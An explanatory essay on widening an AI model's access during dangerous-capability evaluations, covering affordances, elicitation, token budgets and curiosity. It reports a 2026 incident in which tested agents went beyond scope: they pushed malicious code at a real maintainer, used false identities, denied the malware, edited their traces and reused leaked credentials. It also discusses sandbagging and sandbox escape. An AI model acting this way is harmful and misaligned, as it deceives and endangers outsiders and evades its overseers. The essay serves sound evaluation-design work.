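# Giving an AI model more access in the middle of an evaluation: reasons, risks and rules

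## What does it mean to give a model more access during an evaluation?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its own staff and often outside testers test whether the model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. They set it practice tasks with certain tools, a certain amount of computing time and usually some limit on what it can connect to. Sometimes the model gets stuck or does something unexpected, and partway through the study the evaluators give it something it did not have before, such as a piece of software, a password or an internet connection, to see what it does next.

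"Access" here means the model's access to the world. Writers on AI testing often use the word for how much of the model a developer lets evaluators see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the evaluator's access into access to the model itself, information about it, and time to study it. An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its responses. With white-box access, she can also inspect its internal workings and retrain it. The evaluator's level of access doesn't determine what the model can reach. An evaluator with white-box access may keep the model in a sealed environment, and one with black-box access may connect it to the open internet. The two kinds of access overlap when an outside evaluator wants to test a model without its safety filters, which generally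 requires the developer's permission.

### Affordances, capabilities and propensities

The technical term for what evaluators hand over is "affordance". *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems, defines a system's available affordances as "the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that are open to it. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo, keeps the definition almost unchanged and adds the term "permission" for what a system's operators authorise it to do with an affordance. In its example, a system has a connection that lets it read posts on a social media site but has no permission to publish any. A model can disregard a limit on its permissions if only an instruction enforces it, whereas a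 missing connection stops the model whatever its instructions are.

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. An affordance, such as an email account, is different from both. A model that can write a message and pass it to a mail server keeps that capability on a machine with no network. Whether the model, once it has an account, emails a stranger and tries to persuade him to reveal his password depends on its propensities. If the evaluators take the account away, the emails stop, but the model's capabilities and propensities don't change.

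Saying that a model "can" do something is ambiguous. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action between the claim that Jian can hit a home run and the claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. Sharkey and colleagues divide AI capabilities more finely, into three kinds. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any imaginable affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. A model with the skills to browse the web but no internet connection has an absolute capability to browse, but not a contextual one. Reachable capabilities are what the system can do now plus whatever it could do after using its present affordances to get more. Their example is GPT-4, an older model, which may fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could find a calculator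 online if it had a browser.

The calculator is a harmless example of how one affordance can lead to others. This matters a good deal for mid-study changes, because an evaluator who grants an affordance for a single purpose also grants the others it leads to. On this account, a new affordance leaves the model's absolute capabilities unchanged and enlarges the other two sets.

The scheme does not classify documents cleanly. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts, and databases that a model consults, as parts of the system, so pasting a hacking manual into the prompt changes the system's absolute capabilities. The same manual in a folder the model can open looks much more like an affordance. Either way, the evaluator has to decide whether to provide the manual, so it is simplest to call it an affordance in both cases.

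### What happens in a dangerous-capability evaluation

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers try to get a model to do a specified harmful thing in a controlled setting, so that the developer learns of the ability before release. Getting the model to perform at its best is called elicitation. One success in any setting proves that the capability exists. Failure proves much less, because a test of behaviour cannot conclusively rule a capability out. Separate tests measure propensity, or what the model tends to do, and Sharkey and colleagues expect these to be harder. A tendency shows up only across a representative sample of settings.

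Most of the examples here come from computer security, where evaluators use two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network of many machines on which an attack takes a long series of steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses both. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Ranges have since become harder. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve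 Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved a range in every completed run, although it was better defended and had no deliberately planted way in.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that turns its output into commands and returns the results so that it can work over many steps. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching other systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes Inspect, an evaluation framework in which the controlling program runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. The accompanying protocol separates three ways of isolating a model: restricting its tools, protecting the host machine, and controlling what it can reach over the network. An evaluator can loosen one of these without loosening the others.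 AISI also acknowledges that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, which is one reason studies run into missing tools.

Released models usually come with safeguards, meaning filters and monitors that block dangerous use. Evaluators often switch them off for capability tests, as AISI did on Zero Energy, to measure what the model could do without them.

The model version, safeguards, tools, network, information supplied, budget and instructions together make up the configuration of a test. A run is one attempt by a model at one task in one configuration. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups similar details under a system's "identity conditions", which include its name, version and architecture, and its "operational context", which includes its settings, auxiliary tools, computing budget and hardware. For Mythos Preview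 on The Last Ones, the configuration included network access to the range, an explicit instruction to attack it, and a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The result of three out of ten applies to that configuration, and the evaluators would need an argument or a further test to show that it carries over to another.

### What evaluators can grant

A grant is a decision by evaluators to give the model an affordance it did not have. If they make one or more grants after the study has begun, each widening what the model can reach, that is an escalation. The things they can grant fall roughly into seven kinds:

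- Tools, such as a network scanner, a browser or a program that runs code.
- A network connection, which may lead to one named machine or to the whole internet.
- Credentials. A password opens one door, but some credentials open others: Stix and colleagues point out that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage their keys can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.
- Information: a manual, a map of the network, some source code, a hint about where the weakness lies.
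- Time or computing budget. This connects the model to nothing new and can still change the outcome. AISI found that Mythos Preview's progress on its ranges kept improving right up to the limit of 100 million tokens.
- Human help, where somebody answers the model's question or carries out a step for it. Professional security testing has a name for the equivalent help to human attackers who are stuck, a leg-up.
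- Removal of safeguards. No tool changes hands, but actions that a filter would have blocked now go through.

Granting one kind of access often grants others. An internet connection also gives the model tools and information, and possibly human help, if it can find someone willing. An evaluator who thinks of web search as a convenience feature could connect a supposedly offline model to the web without touching the network settings. Several model providers run web search on their own servers, outside the evaluator's sandbox, so the sandbox's network rules do not govern it. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to the testing organisation's evaluation software, tells evaluators to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access.

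### Planned, deliberate, and at whose request

Grants of the same kind can differ in whether the study plan included the change, whether anyone decided on it, and whether the idea came from the evaluator or the model.

| What happens | In the plan? | Deliberate? | Who asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators connect the model to the internet from the first run so that it can fetch tools | Yes | Yes | Evaluator |
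| The plan provides for a connection after a set number of failures, and evaluators open it | Yes | Yes | Evaluator |
| An evaluator notices a failed download and opens a connection to see what the model will do | No | Yes | Evaluator |
| The model reports that it needs a connection, and an evaluator agrees on the spot | No | Yes | Model |
| A set-up error connects the test environment to real systems | No | No | Nobody |
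| The model breaks out of the sandbox | No | Not by the evaluators | Nobody |

A study plan can set the scope of a test (the targets, actions and networks it authorises) and its stop conditions, which are events that end or pause a run or the whole study. It can also provide for escalation, as in the second row of the table. The first row describes cyber tests from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in which some agents used the internet against real people. This was not escalation, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access from the start. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened that access.

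A model can gain access by accident, though strictly speaking this is not a grant because nobody decided to give it. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes incidents in which test environments inadvertently gave models from Anthropic and Meta access to real systems. It also describes OpenAI models taking access they had not been given, by escaping a sandbox and reaching the internet.

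It matters who asked for the extra access, because a capable model might ask for reasons of its own. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the outside is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. If it is capable enough, it may persuade them to connect it to the internet, in which case its reachable capabilities were always large, even if its contextual capabilities looked small. Stix and colleagues have the same worry about future systems and poorly informed users. Most requests will presumably be innocent, and Sharkey and colleagues' framework suggests that an advanced agent should have to ask a human before it goes online. Still, the risk is a reason to record who first suggested the extra access. At least one piece of METR's software takes this risk into account. When it rejects a request for web search, the error message leaves out the name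 of the setting that would permit the search, because the model under test may be reading the message.

A grant of access is curiosity-driven when it is prompted by something the evaluators have just observed and was not part of the study plan. A connection scheduled months ago does not qualify, however curious the researcher is about the outcome. The definition also covers unplanned grants by an evaluator who, after seeing a result, believes she is only repairing a faulty test. "Curiosity-driven affordance escalation" is a description of this practice, not an established technical term.

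### The model that lacks a tool

Suppose a laboratory is testing an unreleased model on a cyber range, in a sandbox with no internet connection. In run after run, the model explores part of the network, finds what looks like a way in, and tries to download a common tool that any human attacker would already have. The download fails. The model tries a few substitutes without success, exhausts its budget, and receives a failing score. The evaluator who reads the transcripts suspects that the missing tool is to blame, though the model might have failed even with it, and she begins to wonder what the model would do with an internet connection.

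She wants to know whether the model could finish the range if it had the tool, and what it would do with a connection. The first question is about capability, and she may be able to answer it with the sandbox still closed by copying the tool in herself. The second is largely about propensity, and to answer it she would need to open a connection or build an imitation good enough that the model behaves as it would with a real one.

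At the stricter of the two isolation levels in METR's software, a sandbox starts with no internet access and a task cannot enable it, but the evaluator can do so with one line of configuration. She can list only the sites that distribute software packages, or enter an asterisk to open the whole internet on every port. Access to the package sites would probably be enough to get the missing tool. The asterisk would also let the model reach code-hosting services, file-transfer services and the people who use them.

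If she opens either connection, the grant is deliberate and unplanned, and the request is hers. Although the model never asked for internet access, it influenced her request, because she got the idea from seeing its downloads fail in one transcript after another.

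## Why do evaluators widen access after a study has begun?

Evaluators usually can't tell from a failing score why the model failed. A model that kept trying to download a missing tool may have failed because it didn't have that tool. But it may also have lacked the skill, misread its instructions, or run out of budget a few steps from the end. There is even some chance that it failed on purpose. The transcripts can make one explanation look more likely, but to check it the evaluator has to change the configuration and run the test again.

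Besides The Last Ones, AISI tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The model did not finish it. AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. To test it on the industrial part, evaluators would have to get it past the obstacle, for instance by giving it a password, and the result would then measure its performance with that help.

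### What a failure can mean

Each explanation for a failure calls for a different change.

| Possible explanation | What the evaluator can change | What would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Nothing, just repeat the run | Some of the repeats succeed |
| A missing tool | Supply that tool and nothing else | Runs get past the point where they used to stop |
| Poor instructions or a faulty scaffold | Rewrite the prompt or repair the software | The same mistake disappears across many runs |
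| Too little budget | Let the runs go on longer | Successes arrive late |
| Deliberate underperformance | Retrain the model briefly on examples of success | The score jumps after very little training |
| Inability | All of the above | Nothing helps, though something untried still might |

Repeating the run is the simplest of these and easy to forget. Suppose a model's true success rate on a range is 30%. It will fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and five times in a row about a sixth of the time. If an evaluator gives the model a tool after three failures and the fourth run succeeds, the model may have succeeded without the tool's help. METR noted in an example evaluation protocol from March 2024 that success could vary a lot between runs even with identical agents and prompts.

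Of the possible explanations for a poor result, extra access does least to test deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a model that recognises a hacking test and does badly so that its developer will adopt weaker security. Such a model can fail as easily with an extra tool as without it. Retraining is more promising. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tests this on models trained for the study to hide a capability until they saw a password. Better prompts recovered the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on a coding task with the models built to be most resistant.

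Retraining needs examples of success, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has examples of skills that humans lack. The essay *when does capability elicitation bound risk* raises the possibility that a model would do better with its own inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations. Training on those demonstrations could then leave part of its ability hidden even though the model isn't resisting.

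### Which failures should evaluators repair?

In March 2024 METR published guidelines for elicitation that cover when to change a test already under way. The aim was to measure what the model could do with a moderate amount of further work, because someone who steals the model, a determined user or the developer's own staff might do that work later. Evaluators first improve the prompts, tools and scaffold on a development set of tasks, then run the model on a separate test set. They then read the transcripts and sort the remaining failures.

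METR calls a failure "spurious" if it doesn't reflect the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. An example is a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions. Evaluators should repair such failures even during the final test. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce these failures on the practice tasks but leave them alone in the final test. METR calls a third kind "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task could hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but training it to check less will cause more mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators may either repair these failures in the final test or try to reduce them on the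 practice tasks and accept those that remain.

Whether the evaluator should supply the tool that the model was missing depends largely on what the study's designers intended. METR's examples of bugs include a missing resource that the task requires, a software library that is no longer available, and a sandbox more restrictive than intended. If the designers meant the tool to be there, the evaluator can justifiably supply it and rerun the task. If they blocked network access on purpose, the failed download was part of the test, and supplying the tool changes the test.

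The guidelines make a similar distinction for information. METR treats a failure as spurious if the model lacked information that would help on any task, such as today's date or an explanation of how the scaffold works. If the model only lacked a clue to one particular task, the failure counts as real. So an evaluator who tells the model where the weakness lies, even with a small hint, is helping it with the task rather than fixing a spurious failure.

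METR wanted evaluators to declare at the end that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It also warned them not to use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. Both rules make sense if the worry is a developer who wants its model to look harmless, but they don't stop an evaluator from making repairs until the model succeeds. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked experimentally that the kinds of failure behave as it expected.

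AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, asks researchers to establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and report negative as well as positive results. It counts access to a command line or the internet as an elicitation technique, alongside better prompting. By AISI's definition, then, an evaluator who adds either kind of access to improve a model's score is doing elicitation, and she should follow the same steps.

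AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, specialist knowledge and computing resources. Evaluators can therefore choose affordances by asking what a particular kind of attacker would have and supplying that, whereas an instruction to get the best possible performance would justify supplying almost anything.

### Why a failed test never settles the matter

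Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations never establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because a failed test can't rule a capability out. Somebody may later find a better combination of prompts, scaffold and tools, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have already found the best one.

One example comes from a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data into memory than it has room for. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Then a Google team built a new scaffold, Project Naptime, and the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The first result had greatly understated what the model could do.

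How much this matters depends on the threat. If the concern is misuse, evaluators only need to be better at drawing out a model's abilities than the people who might misuse it. That is difficult but possible in principle, particularly if the evaluators can retrain the model and the attackers can't. If the concern is a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic, because the model might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered.

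The argument is a good reason to try another configuration after a failure, but it is an equally good reason after the second failure and the tenth, so an evaluator needs a separate rule for when to stop. Under the practical rule in METR's 2024 protocol, she can stop when another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test. The model's true upper limit remains unknown, but she can defend her decision to stop there.

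### How much access and budget change the result

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early estimate of the effect of tools. It reviews published improvements that developers had made to models after the main training, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. The original studies used different tests and scales, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model to perform equally well without the improvement.

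"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the improvements it studied helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. For example, Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about twenty times as much compute to train.

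These numbers are rough as well as old. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate, and a gain on arithmetic questions may not carry over to other tasks. Toolformer had also been trained to use its tools, for about 0.1% of the cost of the original training. An evaluator who adds a tool midway through a study gets the benefit only if the model can already use it. Most models today come with that training, so giving a model a tool without further training presumably helps more now than it would have in 2023.

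The best evidence from 2026 is about budget. AISI and Irregular, a security company, each tested models released up to November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks, with much larger budgets than usual (50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular). According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models also improved, but newer ones made better use of the extra tokens. An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, which is cheap for one attempt, but a proper study needs many tasks and several repeats of each.

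The effect is stronger on the cyber ranges. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A study that stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models able to finish with a larger budget. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

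AISI's suggested explanation is that the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, both on its own cyber tasks and on METR's software tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work took billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to matter most for judging danger. AISI has called a limit of 2.5 million tokens relatively low, but one reason to keep such a limit is that using the same one for every model lets AISI compare them.

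A larger budget doesn't help on every kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of tasks outside security. Each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with feedback after each answer on whether it was correct (or, on the medical questions, its score). To let the models use the extra tokens, the software replaced earlier parts of long runs with a summary and allowed models to submit answers repeatedly.

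| Test | From the usual budget to the largest tried | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
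| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The large gains in the table have margins of error almost as large, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget not helping, since multiplying the budget by more than 600 had almost no effect. The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because they are measured from usual budgets that were already generous. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

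McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's cyber results. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, which had apparently gone as far as it could, and the newest, a later version of Mythos Preview, which had levelled off near the top. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model is weak or that it has nearly finished the range.

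Telling a model whether its answer is right is also an affordance, and evaluators may provide it without realizing it, for example by typing "no, try again" during a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit raised the success rate by 25.2 points for models that were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points for models that weren't.

Unlike other kinds of added access, a larger token budget still lets an evaluator measure how the model does with less. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at any budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that many tokens, so one set of long runs also gives the result for every smaller budget. An evaluator who extends a run from 10 million tokens to 50 million still has the 10-million result, unless the model had been pacing itself to a limit it knew about.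 A run that starts with a new tool is different from the first step, so she can't use it to work out what would have happened without the tool.

### Real attackers have the internet

If a model in a sealed sandbox fails because it can't download a common program, the evaluators have tested it under a restriction that no real attacker would face. A person using a model to break into a company can download tools, read documentation and look up newly published weaknesses. Testing the model without an internet connection may therefore understate the threat, which is a reason to give it one.

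AISI took roughly this view when it allowed internet access in the tests behind its 2026 incident. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the institute had also switched off some safeguards for those tests to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Allowing internet access fits with a longer effort to make the tests less artificial. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticizes ordinary capture-the-flag exercises for being too simple and too unlike real networks, and for representing defensive monitoring poorly.

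The last of these complaints complicates the case for connecting the range to the internet. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Sealing a range makes the attack unrealistically hard because the attacker lacks the internet, while leaving out defenders makes it unrealistically easy. If an evaluator adds only the internet, she removes just the error that made the model look weak, and the result may be less accurate than before.

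Copying the missing tools and manuals into the sandbox would often supply most of the realism that a capability test needs. People, and online services that respond to what the model does, are harder to copy. The realism argument for live access is therefore strongest when evaluators want to know how the model would behave towards them, but a live connection in those cases also exposes somebody to the model's actions.

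A realistic setting also matters because models often detect that they are in a test and may behave differently when they do. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated tests in which one model invents a situation, simulates the surrounding software, and monitors how another model responds. To measure realism, they showed the model under test one transcript from a simulation and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. With ordinary simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the simulated transcript only 10% of the time. The figure rose to 26% when the simulator drafted several versions of each step and revised them with advice from the model under test.

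On coding tasks, they also ran the model inside the same software that programmers use with it. That raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for the newer Opus 4.8. So evaluators can make a test more convincing without connecting it to anything real, but it still rarely fools the stronger models. Someone who wants to know how Opus 4.8 would behave in the world still has reason to want more than a simulation.

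### What is the answer worth?

An evaluator with a plausible reason to open a connection still has to ask whether the information she would gain is worth having. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better her decision would be, on average, if she had it.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm, in whatever units the developer uses to compare harms and expenses. Safeguards cost 10 and, to keep things simple, prevent the harm completely. Without a test, releasing the model unprotected has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the developer does better to pay 10 for safeguards. With a perfect test, it pays for safeguards only if the model is dangerous, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The test saves 10 − 2 = 8, so the developer should pay at most 8 for it.

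If the developer will apply the safeguards whatever the test result, it pays 10 with or without the test. The test is therefore worth nothing for that decision, no matter how accurate it is or how surprising the result might be.

Real tests aren't perfect. The next table keeps the same numbers and varies how often the test catches a dangerous model, assuming it never raises a false alarm.

| Test | Expected cost of the best policy | Most the test is worth |
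|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| Catches a dangerous model half the time | 10 | 0 |
| Catches it 90% of the time | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Perfect | 2 | 8 |

The test in the second row, which finds half of the dangerous models, provides some information but not enough to change the developer's decision. If the model fails such a test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 11% (0.1/0.9). An unprotected release then has an expected cost of about 11, still slightly more than the safeguards, so the developer applies them anyway. With these numbers, a test has to catch more than five in nine dangerous models before a failure would lead the developer to skip the safeguards.

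This is the best case for widening access midway. If the sealed sandbox was the test in the second row, and the model has just failed it, one further grant that settled the question perfectly would reduce the expected loss from 10 to about 1.1. The grant is therefore worth up to 8.9, a little more than a perfect test was worth before the study began, because the first test was too weak to settle anything. The evaluator has to subtract the grant's downsides from this, including the harm it might do to outsiders. If copying the tool into the sandbox would answer the question just as well, opening the internet would add risk without improving the decision.

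The numbers are invented, and no evaluator will have such neat ones. But evaluators can still ask which decision the extra access is meant to inform, and which result would change that decision. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda drawn up with more than 100 participants, similarly describes the purpose of risk assessment as finding out how severe and how likely a harm is, so that developers can tell whether a risk has crossed a threshold that demands action.

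Suppose a company's policy requires its strictest safeguards as soon as a model completes a range even once. If the model has already done so twice, giving it a connection that lets it finish faster may be interesting, but it won't change what the policy requires. The connection might still matter to another decision, such as how to design the safeguards, and the evaluator should then be able to name that decision. Access granted out of curiosity can also inform a decision, and an unexpected transcript may well prompt the most useful run of the study.

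### Findings that nobody planned for

A serious objection is that a value-of-information calculation covers only the possibilities somebody has listed, and the risks most worth finding may not be on the list. The calculation therefore leaves out the value of looking for unexpected dangers.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that in any evaluation, testers find only what they think to test for. For example, a model trained on both text and genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts had missed. In 2024, METR predicted that people with time to study a new generation of models would probably discover many new risks, as well as unexpected obstacles to risk. A test limited to questions from the study plan would miss some of these risks and obstacles.

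The reply is right that exploration is valuable, but this gives only limited support for widening access during a study. The discoveries that Barnett and Thiergart have in mind could come from any open-ended study of a model, including one that stays inside a sandbox. AISI says that the models identified attack paths it had not intentionally placed in Zero Energy, the range without a planted way in. The designers had left room for surprises in advance. An evaluator can likewise plan for exploration by setting aside part of her budget for exploratory runs, without knowing what she'll find.

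It is harder to say what she should do when a surprise appears in a study that left no such room. If she ignores it, she may miss something important. If she follows it up on the spot, she chooses the test after seeing the result, which also gives her a chance to report selectively. For most surprises, she can instead write down what happened and design a new run to investigate it. This takes some time, which could be a real drawback if the model will be released in a week, but the developer can weigh that delay.

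### Curiosity as a motive

Evaluators may also widen access because they badly want to see what happens. Psychologists have studied that feeling, though not in this setting.

George Loewenstein's *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994) proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap feels like a deprivation, and they look for the missing information partly to get rid of that feeling. On this theory, people need to know something about a subject before they can be curious about it, and their curiosity tends to grow as they get closer to knowing all of it. For example, someone who knows the capitals of 3 American states is likely to think of herself as knowing 3, while someone who knows 47 is more likely to think of the 3 she's missing.

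Loewenstein described an experiment in which people could click on covered squares on a computer screen. For some people each square hid a picture of a different animal, while for others the squares together hid one large picture of an animal. The second group uncovered more squares, and each click gave them another piece of a picture they could see was incomplete.

A transcript that breaks off at a failed download looks like a strong case of an information gap, because the evaluator has watched the model get through much of the network and can see exactly what stopped it. If the theory applies to her, she'll be more curious about this run than about one that failed at the first step, even if the missing tool would have mattered just as much in that one. Her curiosity is then a poor guide to how much the answer is worth. Loewenstein also thought curiosity was intense but short-lived, and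 often disappointing once satisfied.

Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan's *The Pandora Effect* (2016) tested whether people would satisfy their curiosity even when they expected something unpleasant. In the first of four experiments, 54 students who thought they were waiting for a study to begin could pass the time by clicking pens left over from an earlier one. One group had five pens with red stickers, which would give them an electric shock, and five with green stickers, which wouldn't. The other group had ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some would give a shock. Students who knew what each pen did clicked about three on average, one green and two red. Those who didn't know clicked about five.

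The effect also appeared with unpleasant sounds. Participants saw 48 buttons that played either running water or fingernails on a blackboard. They clicked about 39 buttons when most were marked with a question mark, and about 28 when most labels identified the sound. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards. Hsee and Ruan also found that curiosity had less influence when they first asked people to predict the consequences of their choice.

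Johnny Lau and colleagues (2020) found a related result with a different design, so their study is not a direct replication. They showed people magic tricks and let them gamble for a chance to learn the secret, with the risk of an electric shock if they lost. The more curious people were about a trick, the more willing they were to gamble.

Neither Loewenstein nor Hsee and Ruan studied AI evaluators, and their results may not fully apply to them. The pens were useless, whereas an evaluator's discovery might protect someone. An evaluator also has colleagues who can object, and more at stake than a student killing time before an experiment. But the students who clicked a pen took the shock themselves. If an evaluator opens an internet connection out of curiosity, the harm may fall on people who don't know that a test is taking place.

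## What happened when models under test reached the live internet?

In July 2026, an AI agent that AISI was testing proposed a malicious change to the code of an open-source software project and invented other users who urged the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, refused the change. The agent could reach the project because AISI allowed internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

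### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. The evaluators gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off safeguards called cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems but not from the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the scope of the test and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to the company's own model, Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

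| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched online for anything connected with the range and settled on an unrelated software project. It tried to get malicious code into the project, used false identities to pressure the maintainer, wrote to people under invented names, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered carrying on under a new identity. The timeline of these events in AISI's technical report covers 34.5 hours.

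According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. It also made a server in its test environment that held attack code meant for the practice range reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted the server.

The access token shows how one affordance can lead to another. AISI found that an agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used what it had left. The evaluators had granted an internet connection, and through it some agents got credentials that no evaluator had supplied. The runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent could change what the next one found.

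AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment set up for that purpose, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

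On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert also depended partly on luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the software project, and an agent that kept to ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for earlier cases it might have missed.

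### The causes that AISI named

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to solve the range. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but it kept looking for a way in, and some of the ways it found involved real people.

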